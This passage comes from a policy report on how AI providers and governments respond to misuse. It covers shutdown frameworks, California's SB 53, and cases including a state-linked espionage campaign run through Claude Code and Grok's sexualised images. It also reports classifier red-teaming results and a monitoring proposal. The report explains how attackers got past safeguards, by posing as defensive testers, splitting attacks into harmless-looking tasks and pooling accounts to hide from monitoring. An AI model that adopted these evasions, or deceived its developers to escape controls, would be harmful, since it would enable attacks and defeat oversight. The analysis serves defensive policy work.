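| Meta | It does not release a model that significantly helps attackers towards a catastrophe, and stops development if a model would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk | A described level of help to attackers | The condition takes effect before release |
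| Microsoft | It pauses development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce | A judgment about the remaining risk | The pause may extend to models in service, depending on the meaning of "deployment" |

Microsoft's condition comes closest to a rule for withdrawal, but the quoted sentence is ambiguous about whether "deployment" includes keeping a model available. If it does, the company has promised to take a model offline when it cannot control a risk. If "deployment" means only releasing a new model, existing customers would keep their access.

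At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or their designee makes the final decision, which can include accepting the remaining risk. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to what it calls the appropriate governance function.

OpenAI can do more to a deployed model than these conditions suggest. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it can quickly roll back to an earlier model worldwide and restrict functions such as tool use. It had already rolled back GPT-4o after an update made the model excessively flattering. That problem was a fault in the model, not misuse, but a rollback would also work against misuse that depended on a new version. OpenAI also said it has thresholds for escalating incidents internally, but did not disclose them in its answer.

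Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the institute a more detailed answer. It claimed it could return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It also reported an emergency plan with a named incident commander, staff on duty around the clock and a threshold for starting the response. The institute's summary does not give this threshold either. Both answers are the companies' own accounts, so they are weaker evidence than an outside test, but they suggest that the companies had prepared for an emergency in more detail than their public policies show.

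### Reporting serious incidents

The Future of Life Institute also checked whether eight companies had frameworks for reporting serious incidents. It found no information on one at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, it pointed to a 2023 Chinese regulation that requires providers to remove unlawful AI-generated content promptly, adjust their models where necessary, and report both the incident and any misuse by users to the authorities. The institute notes that this duty is mainly about controlling information and does not directly address catastrophic harm.

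Three of the five Western companies nevertheless published accounts of how people misused their models. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly described operations they had stopped, and in January 2025 Google reported on attempts to misuse Gemini. These three and Meta had also agreed, through the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared incident information with the industry. The published accounts are voluntary, so companies can choose which cases to describe and wait until they have dealt with them.

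The institute credits two companies with commitments to inform a government. Anthropic promised in 2025 to notify a US agency if a model needed stronger protections than its basic standard. Google DeepMind aimed to share information if a model had reached a critical capability level and posed a material risk to public safety that the company had not reduced. Both commitments depend on a model's capabilities, so they could leave a government uninformed about widespread misuse of a less capable model. Under its framework, xAI may notify the police of an imminent threat but does not commit to doing so.

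The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the institute's benchmark for this indicator. Companies that sign the code agree to report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on its severity. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and any corrective action. A regulator can therefore see whether a company chose containment or shutdown, but only after the event.

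### SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires a large developer of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

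#### Catastrophic risk

xAI's December framework quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. Bills on shutdown from late 2026 reuse these figures. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

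- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Only the provision on weapons clearly covers a person who uses a model as a tool. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write its attack software, directs the attack itself and causes $2 billion of damage to a hospital network. The damage is well above the law's threshold, but the attack appears to fall outside the definition because people supervised it throughout. The definition also requires a single incident, so it excludes another common pattern of misuse, in which many small frauds add up to a very large loss. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered an attack on critical infrastructure like the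 gang's, with a damage threshold of $500 million.

#### Critical safety incidents and deadlines

The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The first is harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. The second is death or bodily injury that results from someone obtaining or altering a model's weights without permission. The third is death or bodily injury that results from the developer losing control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

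Most misuse of a hosted service could be reportable under this law only as harm from a catastrophic risk. A developer that discovers a universal jailbreak need not report it unless someone has used it to cause such harm. SB 1047 would have set a lower threshold, requiring only an increased risk of critical harm.

The law's reporting section, which CounselStack reproduces, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The 15-day deadline may allow time for a careful account, but attackers can copy a working method of misusing an online service within hours. The state therefore cannot count on receiving the report in time to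 influence the developer's first response.

The report must give the date of the event, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly, and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The law does not require the developer to state whether it banned accounts, restricted the model, or shut it down. Members of the public can also submit reports.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that combines the cases and removes identifying details. It must also omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Customers may therefore never learn from the state which service had an incident or how its provider responded.

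#### Redaction and the missing power to shut down

The law also lets developers redact their published frameworks where necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and must keep the full text for five years. A company that did set a numerical threshold for shutdown could therefore try to redact it by arguing that attackers would exploit it.

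SB 53 gives no official the power to order a shutdown, and it does not require a developer to restrict a model after a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, and it or the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. A developer could write a shutdown rule into its own framework, and the rule would be enforceable because developers must comply with their frameworks. That duty may also discourage firm rules, because a company that promises to shut down under stated conditions breaks the law if it fails to do so. Writing "may" instead, as xAI does, leaves the company free to decide.

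## 2025 to May 2026: misuse met with bans, limits and national blocks

The policies of 2025 left companies largely free to decide how to respond to misuse. In the cases that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google described between 2025 and mid-2026, they banned accounts, strengthened their safeguards and kept their services open. After people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images around January 2026, xAI restricted one feature, three governments blocked the chatbot in their countries, and others investigated while it stayed available.

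### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that was using Claude Code, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

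The group built a program that connected Claude to common, freely available hacking tools. An operator entered a target, and the program divided the attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and passed them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing. They combined a false role with task splitting, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among the ways around filters.

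Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness in a target's systems, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it. An operator needed two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack. People still chose the targets and decided when to break in, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take.

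Anthropic based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. It describes how the group divided the labour. It does not measure how much Claude added to the group's capabilities, since a well-resourced group might have managed some of the intrusions without it. Claude's mistakes also slowed the operators, who had to check its results because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery.

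Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so it is unclear how long detection took. It says only that the false role hid the group long enough to launch the campaign, and that the sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

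Some of the group's accounts may therefore have stayed active for part of those ten days. A full shutdown on the first day would have cut off all of them, along with every other customer. Neither response could have removed the attackers from networks they had already entered, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams.

Anthropic asks why it should keep offering models that people can misuse on this scale, and answers that defenders need the same abilities. Its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence. This is a good reason to keep the model available to security teams, but not necessarily to everyone, because an allowlist like the one O'Brien and colleagues propose could also serve defenders. A better reason for choosing bans is that one group was responsible and Anthropic could trace its accounts. The company also began developing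 earlier detection of autonomous attacks and improved its cyberattack classifiers, but it does not report how well they now work.

### Bans at OpenAI and Google

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). In one case, a Russian-speaking operator used several accounts to develop malware. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so the operator asked for pieces of code that were harmless on their own and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI calls this a "gray zone" because an honest programmer might make the same requests. The company therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each exchange alone, partly to avoid disrupting ordinary users.

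OpenAI disabled the operator's accounts and found no evidence that ChatGPT had provided abilities unavailable from public sources. If it provided none, closing ChatGPT would have done little to reduce the danger. But OpenAI has an interest in this finding and could not verify what the operator did outside its platform.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that scammers, probably in Cambodia, used to target young men in Indonesia. Paid advertisements led the men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The scammers then pressed them on Telegram to pay for a series of "missions". OpenAI judged that the network was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, and banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, which it could not verify.

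A full shutdown would also have taken help away from potential victims. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them. Frequency is only a rough guide to the balance of harm and benefit, because one successful fraud may cost more than many correct warnings save.

Google responded similarly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, an experimental malicious program that asked Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Google disabled the assets behind the program and used what it had learned to strengthen its classifiers and the model. PROMPTFLUX could not yet break into a victim's network, so Google was acting on expected harm. In February, Google (2026) again reported disabling accounts and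 strengthening its safeguards.

Keeping a service open can help a provider catch attackers. An Iranian state-sponsored group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained its control server's address and an encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used this mistake to disrupt the attackers' wider campaign. A provider that closes its service loses this source of information, and the attackers may use another model. Russian government-backed hackers were already using the Chinese model Qwen, through Hugging Face, to steal documents in operations against Ukraine.

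Attackers may also carry on without a model's help. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, and these suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead.

Bans work less well against groups that can easily replace their accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked group that tried to use a script to register premium accounts, bypass sign-up checks and cancel immediately. Another group pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts through a relay service, which can hide an individual user's activity from monitoring. Google suggests that providers analyse network data to recognise such services. Providers that cannot do so may no longer be able to tell offenders from other customers, the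 problem that led the company in O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case to shut down.

The companies' reports are better evidence of how they respond to misuse than of how much they miss. Companies also choose which cases to publish. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns, one against American data centres and the other against US technology policy and tariffs. OpenAI linked the second to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Most of the posts attracted little or no visible engagement, but OpenAI considered the campaigns significant because they targeted its own industry. Detection can also depend on outsiders. The investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began after a lead from WhatsApp.

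### Sexualised images made with Grok

Elon Musk's chatbot Grok is available on his social media platform X and through its own website and app. Its image feature let users sexualise pictures of women and children with simple text prompts, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Computer Weekly reports that it found 53% contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those images showed people presenting as women. These figures suggest that such images were common but do not show how many depicted a real person without consent.

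#### What xAI and X restricted

xAI introduced its restrictions in stages. It first limited the generation and editing of images in the week before 15 January, as Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) records. On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. DW reports that this applied to all users, including paying subscribers. X also said that it would stop users from generating images of people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing wherever this was illegal. Only paying subscribers could still create or edit images through the Grok account, according to Channels TV (2026).

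These restrictions left gaps. Gizmodo pointed out that the rules differed between tagging the Grok account in a post and using the Grok tab on X. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January.

Blocking by location also made protection depend on local law. In the UK, for example, sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already illegal, but creating one was not due to become illegal until 6 February, according to the online safety regulator Ofcom (2026).

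#### Blocks in three countries

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to Berry's *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (2026). Indonesia acted on 10 January, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines later. Malaysia's communications regulator said it was responding to repeated misuse of Grok to generate obscene and non-consensual images, including images of women and minors, according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026). Users in the three countries lost access to the whole chatbot, even if they had never used it to make images. Because Grok remained available elsewhere, these blocks were containment by country, like Italy's restriction of ChatGPT in 2023.

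Malaysian officials met representatives of X on 21 January to seek commitments on preventing misuse and complying with Malaysian law. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that the regulator restored access two days later, after X confirmed that it had put the required security measures in place. The regulator had also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings, though it did not specify what these would involve (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

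Indonesia restored access to Grok on 1 February after X committed in writing to take steps to improve the service and prevent misuse. The communications ministry called the restoration conditional. It planned to keep verifying X's measures and, according to Marketing-Interactive, was prepared to block Grok again if it found violations.

The News reports that xAI promised to modify Grok for the Philippine market and exclude all pornographic content. It is less certain when access returned. On 26 January, ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported that all three countries had restored access by that weekend, which conflicts with Indonesia's own announcement. Marketing-Interactive, reporting Indonesia's decision, wrote that the Philippines might lift its ban.

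Malaysia relied on X's confirmation that its measures were working, while Indonesia accepted a commitment and planned to check it afterwards. Neither country's reported conditions include a measurable test, such as a maximum share of prohibited requests that Grok could still fulfil. Italy's published conditions for ChatGPT were easier for outsiders to check.

#### Investigations without a block

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting UK users. On 12 January, Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images, taken steps to prevent people in the UK from seeing them and removed them quickly. On 15 January, it welcomed X's new restrictions but continued the investigation to find out what had gone wrong.

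If Ofcom finds a violation, it can require changes and impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. To block a site, it must ask a court to order internet providers to cut off access. The court may do so only if the order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK. Ofcom reserves such requests for the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance. In February it said they should not be routine, partly because blocking a site could affect freedom of expression.

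Ofcom's powers also depended on how people used Grok. The UK's Online Safety Act covers images that users share with one another, but generally not images that a chatbot makes for one user, unless they are pornographic or the chatbot searches the internet to produce them. Ofcom could therefore investigate the spread of images on X, but not the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. On 3 February, it was still gathering evidence about X and considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography.

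Other authorities also left Grok available while they dealt with X or xAI:

- California's attorney general began an investigation of xAI before X announced its restrictions of 14 January, according to The Express Tribune.
- Singapore's media regulator held talks with X and said on 20 January that the platform had taken measures to stop Grok from producing such images, as Singapore Law Watch records.
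- The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January.
- The UK's Information Commissioner's Office began investigating X and xAI on 3 February over their use of personal data.

Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports. Removal would also have affected X users who had never used Grok.

### What decided the response

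None of these accounts describes a provider closing a whole service because of misuse. Microsoft's withdrawal of Tay in 2016 is still the clearest precedent, and Claude Fable 5 went offline in June 2026 because of a government order. Companies' misuse reports mainly cover operations they stopped by other means, so a shutdown could have occurred without appearing in them.

The number of victims does not explain which response a company or government chose. GTG-1002 had about 30 targets and the dating scam may have had hundreds of victims a month, but both cases ended in account bans. Malaysia's regulator based its block on the kind of image and the repeated misuse, and gave no number of victims above which it would act.

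A more important factor was whether a provider could stop the misuse by removing a limited number of offenders. Anthropic and OpenAI faced organised groups whose accounts they could connect. Offenders on X were often easy to identify because they tagged Grok in public posts, but anyone could make the images with a simple prompt, so new offenders could replace those X banned. Restricting the feature dealt with both existing and new offenders.

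Restricting the feature was practical because Grok could still answer questions and do other work without editing photographs to undress people. Anthropic had no equivalent feature to remove from Claude Code, since finding weaknesses in software helps both attackers and defenders. It had to rely on bans and better classifiers.

A company can change what its chatbot does, but a government that cannot wait for the company to cooperate may only be able to block the whole chatbot. This may explain why Indonesia and Malaysia responded more broadly than xAI to the same misuse, and why they lifted their blocks once X had promised or confirmed narrower restrictions. X announced its main restrictions three days after Malaysia's block, but by then it also faced investigations in the UK and California, so it is unclear from the timing which of these led X to act.

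Differences in law also affected the outcome. Ofcom needed evidence of continuing non-compliance and a court's approval before it could block a site, while Indonesia and Malaysia acted within days. xAI had no clear reason under its own policy to shut Grok down, because its framework at the time reserved full shutdown for an increased likelihood of a catastrophic event. Sexualised images could harm thousands of people without meeting the framework's definition of catastrophic risk, which came from SB 53.

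## 2025 and 2026: tests of how much misuse classifiers stop

A provider can keep a misused service open only if some narrower measure stops the misuse. After the espionage campaign of September 2025, Anthropic improved its cyberattack classifiers but did not report how well they worked. The most detailed published tests are of classifiers for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers blocked most known attacks and refused few ordinary requests, but skilled, patient testers got past several of the systems.

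### How Anthropic trains and places its classifiers

To train a classifier, Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the classifier should allow and block. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules permit recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas. A language model without safety training then writes many permitted and forbidden requests and answers. Anthropic translates and rewords these examples, and puts some into the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise disguised dangerous requests. It also adds harmless requests from contractors to reduce false positives. To cover a new danger, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

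In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) placed two classifiers around the main model. The input classifier checked the user's request. The output classifier checked the answer as the model produced it, estimating after each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the full answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a set cut-off, the system stopped the answer, but the user had already seen the text produced so far. In an automated test with 10,000 attack prompts, 117 answers had already given away harmful information when the system stopped them.

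### The tests of 2025

This study's best-known results come from two different systems. People attacked a very strict prototype, but its more practical successor was tested only with automated attacks.

Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team the prototype, or attack it to find its weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active and estimate that they spent 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. The testers could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reports contained answers to more than six. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's consumer service, so Anthropic could hardly have sold it.

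The successor was much less disruptive. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance. The increase was larger for people asking about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated attacks about chemical weapons, they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system of this kind for a week. The 339 participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody managed all eight in the first five days, but four participants had by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argues that real attackers would have a harder time. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions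 to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real service it could repair them if it noticed the attack.

The earlier finding of "no universal jailbreak" therefore meant only that one group of testers, in two months, found no single jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions. A jailbreak that got answers to only some of them would not have counted, though Willison objected that it would still have revealed worrying gaps.

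Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who cannot recognise a wrong answer needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In a simple model they use to illustrate this, an unprotected AI system gives a novice a 95% chance of completing each step. With classifiers in place, the novice has a 60% chance of getting an equally good answer and a 40% chance of getting a vaguer one, which leads to success only half the time. The average chance of completing a step falls to 77%, and the chance of completing 50 steps falls from about 8% to about two in a million.

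In the model, the steps are independent and equally difficult, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A novice who fails at one step can often ask again. The argument is also weaker for a trained chemist stuck on a single step, who may need only one good answer.

### A cheaper system in January 2026

Further testing exposed weaknesses in the design with two separate classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every test question. Testers took 27 hours on average to find them. Some requests and answers looked harmless separately but were clearly dangerous when read together, so the researchers built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the request.

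This classifier increased the compute used by the safeguards by half, so the final version first checks every exchange with a probe that needs less compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is high-risk if it led the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

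| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Testers' attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

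The firmest result is that the final design needs about one-fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier. The gain in security is less certain because testers found so few jailbreaks. At the first design's rate, they would have found three or four in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be luck. The designs also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some rounds.

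Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design, and none found a jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Testers in the same reward program had found no such jailbreak for the third design either. Expert testers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, but they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the final classifier design on real traffic without letting it block anything, and found that it would have blocked 0.05% of requests, or about one in 2,000. Some of those requests may have been dangerous, so it would have wrongly blocked at most 0.05% of traffic. But this average covers everyone who used the model, most of whom never ask about toxins or pathogens. The rate also may not hold for a cyberattack classifier, because legitimate security work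 often resembles an attack.

### Four providers under the same attacks

Anthropic's studies tested its own safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models from four companies. They wrote 360 harmful requests, split equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for technical information with little legitimate use, and half made their harmful purpose plain.

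They then built 1,500 attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. A computer combined the components at random for 1,000 of the attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of the five fields. Timm and colleagues call xAI, Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, and the table does the same.

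| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models is a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by this method, if one exists; nobody broke either model for that amount.

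According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field. In the full results, however, the expert's attacks included no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, compared with ten on the earlier Grok 4.3. A model can therefore have poor safeguards overall and still resist these attacks in one of the most dangerous fields.

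Timm and colleagues probably undercounted successful attacks. Compared with human judgments, their automatic graders missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. But Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, and wrong instructions might be useless to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues found that one jailbreak cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. Timm and colleagues cite newer research suggesting that this loss disappears as models become more capable.

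#### What fixed attacks miss

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had already found one after six hours of work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to both that article and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

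FAR.AI may have tested GPT-5.5 after these repairs. Its method was also less demanding, because it used fixed attacks rather than ones that adapt to a model's responses. The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's account of OpenAI's documentation, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release. OpenAI says it fixed the specific attacks the institute reported.

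Better safeguards still make attackers work harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models. The extra time also gives a provider more chances to notice a user whose requests it keeps blocking.

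#### Changing provider

An attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok or Gemini. FAR.AI's researchers did something similar for legitimate reasons when they used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an openly released model, to write many of their harmful requests. They then had other open models rate some of the requests because commercial models frequently refused.

Shutting down the best-protected service would therefore stop few attackers if a less protected one could do the same job, and it might send them to a provider less likely to catch them. But FAR.AI measured how easily each model could be jailbroken and did not compare how useful the models' answers were. If only the best-protected model can do what the attacker needs, its safeguards still prevent harm. That becomes less likely as openly released models improve, and FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* warns that a jailbreak for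 such a model can keep working indefinitely.

### Catching attackers when jailbreaks still work

If attackers can eventually jailbreak any model, a provider may do better to catch them while they are using it. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay by the AI safety organization Redwood Research from the period of Claude 2 and GPT-4, makes this argument about biological weapons. It proposes removing specialist biology from a company's general model and offering it through a separate service that verifies customers' identities. Several AI monitors would check each exchange, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. The company would permanently ban anyone trying to make a weapon and report them to the FBI. It would also ban anyone caught attempting a jailbreak.

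The monitors could miss most dangerous requests and still catch nearly every attacker. Suppose someone needs 100 answers to make a weapon, and the monitors have a 5% chance of detecting each request. The chance of escaping detection every time is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the company would catch about 99.4% of such attackers before they finished. In this example, human experts would need to read only 0.1% of all requests.

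The calculation depends on the attacker needing many answers. The same monitors would catch only 40% of attackers who needed ten answers and 5% of those who needed one. Redwood Research assumes that a novice would need hundreds or thousands, but acknowledges that its case would be weaker if a few very good answers were enough.

It also depends on each request carrying a new risk of detection. An attacker who finds a reliable way past the monitors could use it for all 100 requests. Redwood Research expects the company to ban most attackers before they can perfect such a method. Attackers could practise on open models first, so Redwood wants outside testers to do the same. The company should rely on the system only if these testers would very probably be caught within a moderate number of requests, such as 50.

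Bans and identity checks must also keep an attacker from opening another account. The groups that Google found pooling accounts through relay services were trying to get around these controls. Human reviewers have to act before the attacker finishes, so Redwood Research suggests pausing accounts that accumulate suspicious requests.

Even a 99.4% chance of catching each attacker may be too low if there are many of them. With 200 attackers, the company should expect about one to escape. Redwood Research therefore suggests that the company close its biology service or make detection much more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models. Numerical triggers based on actual misuse are rare. Redwood Research does not explain why it chose three, and a company could apply the rule only if it knew how many investigations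 were open. Closing the biology service would leave the general model available, so for the company's customers as a whole it would be containment rather than a shutdown.

### Pathogens and phishing emails

Even without AI, criminals send phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or paying money. A model mainly helps them write more of these emails at lower cost. The harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of emails that get through, so a classifier that blocks 95% of requests for them removes most of the model's contribution. Emails from the remaining 5% may still hurt people, but no single email is likely to cause a catastrophe.

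Redwood Research reasons similarly about cybercrime in general. It suggests that a provider might have to keep criminal requests below 100,000 to keep damage below $100 million, which implies an average of $1,000 of damage per request. For biological weapons, 100,000 requests would be far too many, because if an attacker needed 500 answers, that would be enough for 200 attempts to build a weapon.

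A pathogen can spread from person to person after a single release, and the provider cannot recall it. Stopping 999 attackers does not make up for the deaths the thousandth might cause. For this kind of harm, a provider needs to know how likely it is that at least one attacker will get enough help to succeed. An average block rate does not measure this, especially if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of getting past the classifiers, the rate in Anthropic's automated tests, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting through at least once in 16 attempts.

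Blocking 95% of requests could therefore be too little to stop a patient attacker who faces no other penalty. In Redwood Research's example, the attacker needs 100 answers and is banned after a single detection, so monitors that catch only 5% of requests are enough.

Cyberattacks can resemble either case. Redwood Research accepts a higher failure rate for cybercrime on the assumption that models are not vastly better than human hackers and mainly make hacking cheaper. That assumption suits scam emails and routine malware, but it is less safe for a model that can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a power grid, where one success could do enormous damage. A provider judging a cyber jailbreak therefore has to know what it enables an attacker to do as well as how often it works.

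## June 2026: the US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. The day before the order, officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier.

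### Release, warning and order

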